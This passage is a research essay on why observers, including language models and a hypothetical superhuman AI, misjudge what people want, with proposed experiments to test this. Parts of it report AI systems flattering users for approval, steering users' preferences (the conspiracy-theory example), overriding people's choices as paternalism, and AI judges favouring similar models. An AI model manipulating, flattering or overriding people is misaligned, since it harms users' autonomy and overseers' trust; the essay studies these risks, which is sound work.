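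*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) makes a similar objection to research on projection. Psychologists often study people whose views they already know to be different, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. There, anything that makes people project less will make them more accurate, even if they learn nothing about the other side. The paper compares this to discouraging someone from guessing "tails" when the coin has two heads. Where people are alike, projecting less can make them less accurate. In a 1987 experiment by Hoch, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had projected their own completely.

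Most of the cases also lack a comparison group of equals. Eyal and colleagues' last experiment shows why one is needed. In 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions, each on a seven-point scale. Those who could use any method they liked got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right, compared with about 2.9 expected from random guessing. They thought they had got 12.6 right. If long-term partners do this badly, a doctor's poor predictions about a patient may have little to do with the doctor's greater knowledge or power.

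Schroeder and Epley provide one of the few direct comparisons. Donors to an American charity rated the importance of meaning and purpose to a typical recipient at 6.81 out of 10. In a separate survey, the charity's recipients rated their own psychological needs at 7.92 and a typical recipient's at 7.21. If the two surveys are comparable, the donors' estimate was 1.1 points too low and the recipients' estimate of one another was 0.7 points too low. Recipients had no advantage over the people they were judging, yet their error was almost two-thirds as large as the donors'. The exact share is uncertain because fewer than 40 donors answered and recipients may have overstated their own needs.

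Projection doesn't require a stronger observer either. The 14-month-olds who gave an adult crackers because they liked crackers themselves were far less capable than she was. A gap in knowledge is part of the cause of the curse of knowledge, because an observer can't be misled by knowledge it doesn't have. For projection and underestimation, a gap in capability may only make a common mistake larger, by making the two minds less alike or giving the observer less experience of the target's life.

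### Capability without power, and power without capability

Doctors, parents and farmers usually have both advantages over those they judge, so their mistakes don't show which advantage is responsible, but a few cases separate the two.

Language models and chess programs were more capable than the people they predicted and had no control over them, yet they still made systematic errors. Those errors could have come from something about machines other than their ability, but human students with no power over anyone erred too. Students who knew where Vicki had lost her violin, or what the man on the answering machine thought of the comedian, credited other people with knowledge those people lacked, though the effect was small in the violin case. So a capability gap can produce this kind of error even when the observer has no power over the person being judged.

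However, the network design that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3 predicted people's moves well after training on their games, even though the same design could also produce a very strong player.

The research on rank and feelings of power comes closest to testing power alone, but it found no clear overall effect, and hardly any of it concerned preferences. Charity donors have some control over what recipients get and no obvious advantage in reasoning. However, their power probably explains little of their mistake, because fellow recipients made a similar one.

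Healthy people imagining life on dialysis had no control over the patients and knew less than they did about what it was like. People can therefore fail to foresee adaptation without being more powerful or knowledgeable than those they are judging. The mistake is more dangerous when the person making it is a doctor who can act on the forecast.

Power may matter most because it lets errors go uncorrected for longer. Someone who orders the wrong meal for a friend will soon find out. A paralysed baby couldn't cry, and a doctor who never told patients they had cancer couldn't learn how they would take the news. The history of these cases fits this idea, but none of the experiments tested it.

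### Thinking harder or asking

The usual advice for understanding someone is to imagine being in their position. Eyal and colleagues told 336 people about experiments that used eight tests of understanding others, and about 68% expected participants who imagined the other person's perspective to do better. In the experiments, imagining that perspective didn't reliably help. When people predicted a partner's or stranger's tastes and opinions, those who tried this approach were slightly less accurate by one measure (their errors were about 0.16 standard deviations larger) and no more accurate by two others.

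One reason is that reducing projection doesn't supply anything better to replace it. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman warn in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006) that people who consider others' perspectives may fall back on cynical theories about them, especially when competing. They may then expect selfishness from others and behave more selfishly themselves.

In the experiment with couples, some people spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the opinions they would have to predict.

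| Method | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| Asking about half the questions | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on which half | 0.65 or 0.66 |
| Asking about all the questions | 8.6 | 0.81 |

Asking clearly helped, though the test made this easy because people heard their partner's opinions and then predicted how the partner would report those same opinions. Even so, the people who asked were not significantly more confident than the others, so they seem not to have noticed how much better their method was. People who asked about half the questions improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers were unrelated, so an answer to one revealed little about the rest. Likewise, an observer who asks a patient about ventilators may learn nothing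 about how she feels about surgery.

The corrections in the other cases mostly follow the same pattern. Telling parents that they tend to underestimate children's difficulties had no clear effect on average, and learning that pigs are intelligent barely changed people's concern for them. Rewording the instructions only slightly improved language models' predictions of people's choices between gambles. By contrast, hens' choices corrected a committee's theory about their feet, and patients' own ratings contradicted healthy people's forecasts. Decision aids changed which operations patients chose. Training models on human choices improved predictions of both gambles and chess moves, although people had made those choices for other reasons and nobody had asked them anything.

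Newborns could not make choices or explain what they felt, so Anand had to measure their hormones. The measurements still gave doctors new evidence from the babies. Doctors could not have gotten this evidence by thinking more about infancy.

Better reasoning was essential in the cases where the observer influenced the answer. Dog owners had watched their dogs for years, and Piaget had asked children directly, but it took cleverly designed experiments by Horowitz and by McGarrigle and Donaldson to separate the answer from the observer's influence.

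A target can also refuse, as Rushen's sheep did when they became harder to drive towards the electric current. Refusal has an advantage over surveys and choice tests because it can happen before the observer thinks to ask. But the observer still has to accept it as evidence, which Cartwright would not do when slaves ran away.

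## What the cases predict for a superhuman modeler of human preferences

The errors in these cases suggest an argument about an AI that knows and reasons far more than the people it serves:

1. Observers who know more than others, or control what happens to them, often make systematic errors about what those others want.
2. The errors come at least partly from the difficulty of modeling a different mind, and not only from human psychology.
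3. A superhuman AI would face the same difficulty.

If all three are true, such an AI would probably make systematic errors about what people want unless something corrected them.

The cases support the first premise, but they can't show how often stronger observers go wrong, and equals also misread each other. We have to check the rest of the argument separately for each kind of error, because an AI could share the causes of some errors but not others.

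### Which errors need a human mind?

The curse of knowledge and over-attribution of rationality seem to occur even without a wide gap in ability. Language models already make similar mistakes about students and gamblers, though they may have learned some of these from human writing. A doctor has to set aside medical knowledge when judging what a patient wants, and a superhuman AI would have to set aside much more, on almost every subject. But the work on chess shows that a design capable of very strong play can predict weak players' moves if it trains on their games, so a wide gap does less harm when the AI has good records of what people did in the same situation.

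What an AI could project is less obvious, since it has no father on a ventilator and no body of its own to worry about. But it does have tendencies, such as which gamble it picks when asked to choose for itself. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) found that popular language models of the time overestimated how many others shared their views, a bias known as the false consensus effect. A model trained on human writing may resemble the average person fairly well, in which case projection would do the most harm to unusual people.

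*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) gives some evidence of this. AI agents chose among pages that a user had already shown they liked, and their choices were less distinctive than random choices from the same pages. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for a personalized one. Both effects are small, and an agent that guessed what most people like would produce them without projecting anything.

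An AI is unlikely to underestimate people's pain as badly as in the newborn case, because people can describe their pain and the AI's training text is full of such descriptions. Milder underestimation is plausible. For example, an AI that learned about homeless people mainly from what others had written about them could underestimate their need for meaning and purpose, as the Berkeley students did.

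A superhuman AI is probably least likely to share the error of failing to foresee adaptation. Healthy people could only imagine life on dialysis, but an AI could draw on the reports of thousands of patients. It would have no such reports for a condition nobody has lived with yet.

### Convenient beliefs without a motive

An AI need not share human motives. For example, an AI advising a farmer saves no money if the hens go without litter, so it doesn't have the farmer's incentive to conclude that they don't want it. This is a good reason to expect fewer self-serving inferences from an AI, but training could produce the same pattern of beliefs even if the AI has no motives.

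Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her business plan. One version of the assistant infers that she wants to hear about the plan's flaws, and another infers that she wants encouragement. If users tend to rate encouragement higher when they first read it, training will favor the second version, even if most of them would wish a year later that they had heard criticism.

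Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of such a conflict in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They analysed 1.5 million conversations for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send what the assistant wrote. Some people later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for distortion.

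In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored a more distorting answer above a less distorting one. The researchers acknowledge that users may truly want to defer. But a system trained on these ratings would learn that people want to hand over their decisions, whether or not they would say so later.

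*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) is less direct evidence. Across 72 experiments, models favoured themselves, and changing a model's information about its own identity changed what it favoured. The results show that a bias we would explain in a person by self-love can appear in a system with no need to protect its self-image, though they don't show that models form convenient beliefs about users.

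### When the AI changes the evidence

Dog owners caused the guilty look by scolding their dogs, then took it as evidence of guilt. An AI that advises people every day could likewise cause the choices it uses to learn their preferences.

Suppose a woman left to herself would watch a comedy on 30% of evenings and a drama on the rest. Her assistant recommends a comedy every evening. She follows the recommendation without thinking 60% of the time and otherwise chooses by her own taste, so she watches comedies on 72% of evenings (60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%). An observer using the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 would infer that comedies are worth 0.94 more to her than dramas, when the choices she would make without the assistant imply 0.85 less.

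If the assistant had recommended dramas instead, she would have watched comedies on only 12% of evenings. The difference between 72% and 12% would show that she was following advice, but an assistant that always recommends comedies has no data on what she does otherwise. Its predictions of her evenings would also be quite accurate, so they would give no obvious sign of a mistake.

Requests can be contaminated in the same way as choices. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) mathematically models users who get advice from an AI that leans towards their existing views. Users who underestimate this leaning take the AI's agreement as evidence that they were right. Two such users with opposite views converge less than they would if they judged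 the leaning correctly. An AI that then measured their opinions would find them firmer than the evidence justified, partly because of its own advice.

Sometimes the AI changes what people want, not just how they behave. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 once he is a believer. If a system maximizes his total score, judging each round by the preferences he has at the time, converting him loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each later one, so its best strategy over three or more rounds is to convert him.

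Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content, which would keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. Bob's scores are invented, so the example shows what a training objective can reward, but not how often real systems behave like this.

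*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. That baseline is hard to know once nearly everyone uses an AI. Refusing to influence people isn't always kind, since they often have to try something to find out whether they like it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this process and finds that some patterns of exposure reveal people's preferences while others keep people from learning what they like. An assistant that only offered the woman comedies could leave her with a preference that reflects what she was given, as with a sow that has only known concrete.

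### Why good predictions may not be enough

Suppose an AI could predict what a person would do in any situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the AI still couldn't work out from her behaviour alone what she wants. Her behaviour depends both on her preferences and on how she turns them into actions, and the AI can observe neither directly.

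A woman who brushes her teeth every night may want healthy teeth and be good at getting them, or she may want rotten teeth and always choose the worst way to get them. More generally, a perfect maximizer of any goal behaves exactly like a perfect minimizer of the opposite goal. If R is her preferences and p is her decision procedure, her behaviour is p(R). If −p is the procedure that treats any preferences the way p would treat their opposite, then applying −p to the opposite preferences, −R, also gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

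Other explanations fit her behavior just as well. She may have no preferences and be following a fixed rule, or she may want to do exactly what she does at each moment and never make a mistake.

Choosing the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the preferences and the procedure adds almost nothing to that length. The theory that she wants whatever she does is probably shorter than the true one, which also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They argue for this last claim without proving it, but if they are right, choosing by simplicity favours the theory that people never make mistakes.

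Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour and a perfect minimizer would say that she wanted healthy teeth. An observer has to assume something that behaviour can't show, such as that people are mostly sensible in pursuing their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and infer that people must share many of them, because we often agree about what others want. An AI trained on human writing could learn many of the same assumptions. The proof therefore shows only that predicting our behaviour better doesn't guarantee that an AI will read our preferences correctly.

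Looking at how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls her opponent's bet, which she would do for different reasons depending on what she wants. If she wants money, she calls because the cards suggest she will win. If she wants to charm him by losing, she calls because his confidence suggests he will win. To use this with a real person, an observer would have to know what the person's brain activity means.

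False beliefs cause a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose Ann leaves her necklace in the left of two boxes. While she is out, her brother swaps it with the scarf in the right box. She comes back and picks up the left box. An AI saw the swap and assumes she knows about it.

Suppose that 95% of the time, Ann takes the box she believes holds the item she prefers, which means β times the difference in value is about 3. If the AI starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either item, and assumes she knows about the swap, her choice will lead it to favour the scarf by about 20 to 1. If she doesn't know about the swap, it should favour the necklace by the same odds. Even an AI that allowed a 10% chance that she had missed the swap would favour the scarf by about 6 to 1.

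Both explanations predict that Ann will keep picking the same box until she opens it. The AI could predict her choice correctly every time and still give her a scarf she doesn't want for her birthday. Telling her what is in each box and letting her choose again would show which explanation is right.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme gap between prediction and understanding in a simulation. Simulated walkers moved around grids in which some squares were rewarding, and a program tried to learn both how the walkers planned and which squares they valued. The table shows two versions of the program observing a walker that always planned perfectly.

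| How the program started | Moves it predicted correctly on new grids | Reward from acting on the inferred preferences, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the walker was close to rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Without that assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The version that was better at predicting the walker had learned almost nothing about what it wanted.

### How far a wrong model of people distorts the result

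An AI will never have a perfect model of how people make decisions, so it matters how much the model's errors distort the preferences it infers. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions an observer with unlimited data can make and still infer preferences that recommend the right plan. If the observer assumes that people choose perfectly, any departure from that assumption can lead it to recommend the wrong plan. An observer who assumes the noisy-choice rule can still find the best plan, as long as the action the person is most likely to take in each situation is also the best one. To rank all plans correctly, the observer can be wrong about β but must be right about the rest of the rule.

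Under every standard model, the inferred preferences can recommend the wrong plan if the model is wrong about how much the person cares about the future, or about what she thinks her actions will lead to. Ann's false belief is an example of the latter. However, Skalse and Abate count anything short of exactly the right plan as a failure. They expect nearly correct assumptions to lead to a similar plan, though they don't prove it.

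In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that even a tiny mistake in the model of a person can lead to a huge error in the inferred preferences. But the person in their proof behaves oddly in exactly the situations that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice. More reassuringly, they also prove that if, roughly, making an option more valuable never makes the person less likely to choose it, the average error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the average error in the model.

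A test with real people supported this. Ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. *Human irrationality* is also encouraging, because in its simulations identifying the right type of bias was often enough, even when the estimate of the bias's strength was wrong.

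These results concern errors in the inferred preferences, not the harm done by acting on them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note that some environments magnify small errors, so there is no general guarantee that a small error will stay harmless when an AI acts in a new environment. An AI that slightly overestimated how much people value convenience might do little harm when planning a bus route but a lot when designing a city. A superhuman AI would probably create many new situations where small errors could have large effects.

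People also change while the AI watches them, as they find out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such a person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If an observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her, but it isn't guaranteed to learn how much better that option is than the others. An AI needs to know how strong her preference is if it has to weigh her first choice against its drawbacks.

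An AI may also read a preference into choices that reveal none. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They said people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. The models still favoured Tenits in their own later choices. The instructions also said that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which may have encouraged the mistake, and both models are now old.

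### Humans who serve ants

In all these examples, people can at least understand their options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens when they can't, imagining humans who faithfully serve ants, as a superhuman AI might serve us, and asking what the ants could want from those humans.

In one story, the humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. A fungus then destroys the colonies, and the humans can do nothing because they have never developed a theory of disease. In another, the humans may do anything the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Nobody can ask the ants, and the Council's members disagree.

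The Council can't use any of the usual standards to determine what the ants want. The ants have never chosen between such options and can't talk about them. An ant that understood space travel would be so different from real ants that the Council might not be able to infer their preferences from its own. Conitzer suggests that the Council might fall back on its own idea of what is good for ants, such as maximizing their pleasure minus their pain. That would replace the ants' values, which the Council was supposed to follow, with the Council's.

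People may not be in the ants' position, because we have language and can learn. A superhuman AI might be able to explain anything important to us, given enough time. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously but doubts we can count on it, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

People may be able to judge an option without fully understanding it. Hens can choose between two cage floors after standing on each, without knowing anything about cage design. People could similarly live with an unfamiliar change for a while and see whether they like it, but this wouldn't work if the change were permanent or altered the person judging it.

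Conitzer also considers an AI that is far more intelligent than people but has no idea what it is like to be human. People might partly make up for this lack of experience by describing their lives, as the dialysis patients did by recording their moods.

### Learning people's biases and asking them

An AI doesn't have to assume that people are rational, because it can learn from data how they go wrong. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, programs inferred walkers' preferences and then acted on them. Programs that assumed the walkers were perfectly rational earned an average of 67% of the possible reward, and those that assumed noisy rationality earned 80%. The two programs that learned how the walkers planned earned 86% and 90%.

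However, one learning method needed some tasks where the walker's preferences were already known, and the other had to start from the assumption that the walker was nearly rational. Both also relied on the walker planning the same way in every grid. They lost accuracy because a neural network only approximated the walker's planning. For a perfectly rational walker, a program with an exact model earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the learning methods.

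A superhuman AI would have much better networks and far more data, so it could probably learn most common human biases. It would be weakest on decisions where nobody knows the person's goal in advance. These include many of the most important ones, such as whether to have an operation or leave a marriage.

Learning about biases also gives an AI more reasons to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann show in a simple model that a system serving an imperfectly rational person can do better by its own measure if it overrides her choices. If it mistakes an unusual preference for a bias, it overrides her goals, which is strong paternalism, while believing it is only correcting how she pursues them, which is weak paternalism.

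Asking is the more promising remedy, as it was for the couples predicting each other's opinions. A doctor may have ten minutes for questions, while an AI could ask a few every day for years and notice when the answers change. Researchers are still working on how to choose the questions, as in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Questions help less when the person trusts the AI so much that she answers "whatever you think is best", or has no experience of what it asks about.

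### Seven predictions

The cases therefore suggest that a superhuman AI would read people's preferences well where it has plenty of evidence about similar people in similar situations, and less well where that evidence is missing or its own advice has shaped the evidence. Of the predictions below, the one about people's knowledge has the most support, because current models already make a similar error, and the one about options that nobody has tried has the least.

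1. The AI will overestimate what people know, and will therefore think they want the results of their mistakes. This should not happen where it has good evidence of what people believed when they chose.
2. It will expect unusual people to want what most people want. The error should disappear for anyone whose own choices and answers it knows well.
3. If training rewards immediate approval, the AI will overestimate how much users want agreement and how much they want it to decide for them. The prediction fails if the reward depends instead on what users think much later, after they have seen the consequences.
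4. The more people follow its advice, the closer its estimates of their preferences will move to its own recommendations, and the more confident it will become. Regularly learning from choices that people make without its advice should prevent this.
5. It will give too little weight to wishes that people seldom write about, and to the wishes of people who write little. This should stop if it asks those people directly and they feel free to disagree with it.
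6. When nobody has tried an option, the AI's estimate of what people would want will lean towards what it judges to be good for them. The lean should be small if people can first try the option and go back.
7. As AI systems get better at predicting choices, their estimates of what people want will improve more slowly. This will be wrong if the predictions improve because the systems have learned to tell people's goals apart from their mistakes.

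## How the predictions could be tested

To test whether an AI misreads what someone wants, researchers must know what that person wants without relying on the AI's judgement or their own. They can't ask a patient in a coma, so the studies Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed used hypothetical illnesses. AI developers have a similar problem. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that people's true preferences are hard to observe, so developers estimate them from a sample of human judgements and train the AI to score well on that estimate.

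Training an AI to score well on an estimate of what answers are worth to people can magnify errors in the estimate. Suppose ten answers are each worth 5 points to people, and the estimate is 2 points too high for five of them and 2 points too low for the others. The estimate is right on average, but the AI will learn to give the overrated answers, so the estimate will be 2 points too high for the answers people actually get. Researchers should therefore test an AI on the options it would choose for people as well as on a random sample.

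Researchers can check the preferences of four kinds of subject: AI models trained to have particular preferences, people who choose again with more time and information, animals in choice tests, and patients or children who can answer for themselves.

### Separating projection from accuracy

The same measurement works for all four. For each judgement, researchers record how much the observer wants something for itself, how much the target wants it, and how much the observer predicts that the target wants it. They put all three on one scale, where 0 is the average target's preference and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Then they fit this equation:

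prediction = a + b × observer's own preference + c × target's true preference + error

Here b measures projection and c measures accuracy. The intercept, a, measures a general bias, such as a tendency to think that everyone wants more treatment than they do. A perfect observer would have a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. Suppose an AI has a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4. If it favours an operation (1) and the patient is against it (−1), it will predict 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4 and wrongly conclude that she is mildly in favour.

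As with surrogates, a positive b is a mistake only if it is higher than the weight that makes the predictions most accurate. If researchers assign preferences to the targets at random, the observer's own preferences carry no information about the targets' preferences, so the best b is 0.

The number of judgements needed depends on how small an effect researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting b at the usual 5% significance level, b has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If both preferences and the error term each have a variance of 1, and the two preferences are uncorrelated, the standard error is about 1/√n for n judgements. Detecting a b of 0.2 therefore takes (2.8/0.2)², or 196, judgements. If the two preferences correlate at 0.6, their effects on the predictions are harder to separate, and researchers need 196/(1 − 0.6²), or about 306, judgements.

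These figures assume that the judgements are independent. If an observer makes five judgements about each target, and its errors about the same target correlate at 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises from 196 to about 275. The observer's own preference also has to vary. When one AI judges 196 people's opinions of the same operation, its own opinion is the same each time, so nobody can separate b from a.

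A poor measure of the target's preference can make an observer seem to project when it doesn't. Suppose an AI always predicts correctly, its own preferences correlate at 0.6 with the targets', and a fifth of the variation in the researchers' measure of the targets' preferences is random error. The regression will still put a weight of about 0.17 on the AI's own preferences (b) and only about 0.72 on the targets' measured preferences (c), because the AI's own preferences help predict the part of the targets' true preferences that the measure doesn't capture.

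*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a similar regression on AI judges that grade other models' answers. It explained each judge's scores by the graded model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Both mattered for every judge, and the coefficient for similarity ranged from 0.35 for a large Llama model to 1.15 for a small one. The study shows that researchers can separate how much an AI judge's scores reflect accuracy from how much they reflect a bias towards models like itself, though favouring a similar model isn't the same as projecting a preference.

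Studies of people don't always show whether someone is projecting or correctly believes that another person agrees with them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in romantic relationships made imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and predicted their partner's. They predicted that their partner would decide much as they did, but only the partner's own answers can show which explanation is right.

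### Weaker models with planted preferences

Researchers can know an AI model's preferences in advance by training them into it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options differed in five features, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from the models' new choices, and these estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. Buchanan and Foster trained two levels of risk aversion into a small Llama model and recovered both almost exactly from how it made choices it hadn't seen in training.

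A test of observers could use such models as targets:

1. Plant random preferences in several small models, and keep the models that follow them when choosing between new options.
2. Ask each observer which of the options it would choose for itself.
3. In a separate conversation, show the observer some of a target's choices, without the character's name, so that its ideas about Macbeth don't affect its answer.
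4. Ask it to predict the target's other choices and how much the target values each feature.
5. Fit the regression for each observer, and compare observers of increasing capability.

The observer has to state its own preferences before it sees the target's, because it might adopt the target's. In another currency experiment by Yechiam and Tarabeih, models that were told people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas favoured Tenits themselves, though less strongly when this cost them more. If researchers asked for the observer's preferences only afterwards, an observer that had adopted the target's preferences could appear to be projecting its own.

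Researchers also shouldn't check the observer against the target's description of itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) planted preferences in Qwen3 models of several sizes. All the models learned to follow these preferences, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to describe them correctly. Two of the middle-sized models tended to describe the reverse of how they chose. An observer that read those two models correctly would seem wrong when checked against their descriptions.

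### Separating the gap from the observer's ability

If all the targets are equally capable, a more capable observer always has a larger capability gap, so researchers can't tell whether its errors come from its own capability or from the gap. They can separate the two by planting the same preferences in models of different sizes and having every observer judge every target. The invented figures below show what to look for.

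| Observer and target | Average error if the gap doesn't matter | Average error if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak observer, weak target | 20 | 20 |
| Weak observer, strong target | 15 | 15 |
| Strong observer, weak target | 15 | 25 |
| Strong observer, strong target | 10 | 10 |

Weak targets may be harder for everyone to read because their choices are less consistent. The middle column shows this case, in which the strong observer reads both targets better than the weak observer does. In the right-hand column, the strong observer reads the strong target better but the weak target worse. If the analogy between the human cases and a superhuman AI holds, the results should look something like the right-hand column. It would be evidence against the analogy if strong observers read weak targets better than weak observers do, and a and b shrink towards zero as capability grows.

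Capability may also change the observer's own preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks they then had to perform, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A weak model's preferences are therefore harder to measure, and random error in measuring them makes b smaller. Projection could seem to grow with capability only because the observer's preferences become easier to measure. Planting strong random preferences in the observers too would reduce this problem. It would also show whether the observer's preferences cause its predictions, since nothing else would link the two.

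*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that the preferences a model displays may also belong to the persona it has adopted. An AI could choose as an assistant for itself but adopt another persona when it predicts a user. But according to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), models standing in for users are too cooperative and keep going until the task is finished, which earlier researchers attributed to their training as assistants. If those researchers are right, the models are projecting an assistant's habits onto the user.

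### When planted preferences don't carry over

The most serious weakness of this design is that a model's preferences in one setting may not predict its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three open models on 15 sets of choices, most adapted from established measures of people's preferences. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In one game, each player received 10 tokens a round and could contribute some to a common good. Contributing raised the players' total earnings but reduced the contributor's own.

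When the models weren't told what to value, the sets of choices suggested that they gave their partner's money as much weight as their own, and gave the environment a good deal of weight too. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's money, and less weight to the environment than the sets of choices had suggested. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than the sets of choices predicted. This was true even in the last round, so difficulty planning ahead can't fully explain it.

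An observer that correctly learned a model's preferences from such choices might predict that the model would share its tokens. The prediction would be wrong, but the observer wouldn't have misread its evidence. Researchers should therefore measure the target's preferences in the setting the observer has to make predictions about, or use only preferences that appear in several settings.

Telling the models what to value made their preferences more consistent. The estimated preferences then had a correlation with the instructions of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the sets of choices. However, models told to care only about the environment gave it average weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in two games, but only 0.42 in a game about using up a shared resource. Telling models to give money a weight of a third or a half produced almost the same estimates in the games (0.47 and 0.48), so a test should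 give models preferences that differ widely.

Preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that models have preferences stable enough to test, although Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each instruction and each game. Even a stable planted preference is much simpler than a person's, so an AI that can work out five fixed weights might still misread someone who both wants an operation and dreads it.

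### People who choose twice

A test on people could use the mistakes they make when they have little time and information. Researchers would ask each person to rate two health insurance plans in ten seconds, using a short summary. A week later, the person would rate the same plans again with unlimited time, a table of likely costs and someone to answer questions. The AI would see only the hurried ratings and predict the later ones. Different people would get different plans, so that the AI's own preference varied. An AI will often prefer the same plan as a well-informed person, so the study would probably need 300 people or more.

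Some people change their minds for no particular reason, so a randomly chosen comparison group should choose a plan in a hurry both times. Suppose 15% of that group switch plans, compared with 40% of the people who get time and information before their second choice. An AI that mistakes hurried errors for preferences will predict that only about 15% of the informed group switch. If it predicts about 40% and correctly identifies who they will be, it isn't making the error that the analogy predicts. Other shoppers should also try to predict how many people switch and who they are. If they do as badly as the AI, its greater capability probably isn't the cause.

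The later choice may not show what people really want, because an explanation can persuade as well as inform. To check for this, researchers could use two accurate explanations, each written by someone who favours a different plan. If people's choices depend on which one they read, there is no single informed preference for the AI to predict.

### Animals and sealed predictions

An AI has probably read about Dawkins's hens, so a test on animals needs new experiments. Before each one, researchers would tell the AI about the species, how the animals had lived, the apparatus and the options. The AI would predict which option the animals will choose and how hard they will work for it, such as how many times a pig will press a plate to get straw. The researchers would keep the predictions sealed until the experiment ended, so that nobody could adjust the apparatus to fit the predictions.

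The AI has never lived in a cage and may have no preference about one, so researchers could instead use what people say they would want in the animal's place in the regression. Then b would show whether the AI assumes hens want what people would want. A b near zero would count against the analogy. So would predictions that were too high about as often as too low, since an observer that underestimates how much animals want things should mostly predict too low.

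Choice tests can miss long-term harm, and their results depend on which options the experimenter offers, so the AI might be marked wrong when it was right about what was good for the animal. The design is also expensive. Reaching about 200 judgements might take ten comparisons for each of 20 species or breeds, and laboratories would have to share the work.

### Patients and children who can answer for themselves

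Researchers could ask patients which treatments they want, hide the answers from the AI and have it predict them from other information. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) comes close to this test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build what it calls the first proof of concept for a patient preference predictor trained by machine learning.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) considers language models trained on a patient's own data to predict whether she would want a treatment. He argues that if the data include her views on the treatment, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the model can at best rely on what similar people want. A good test would therefore remove any direct statement about the treatment from the data and report results separately for patients who disagree with the majority.

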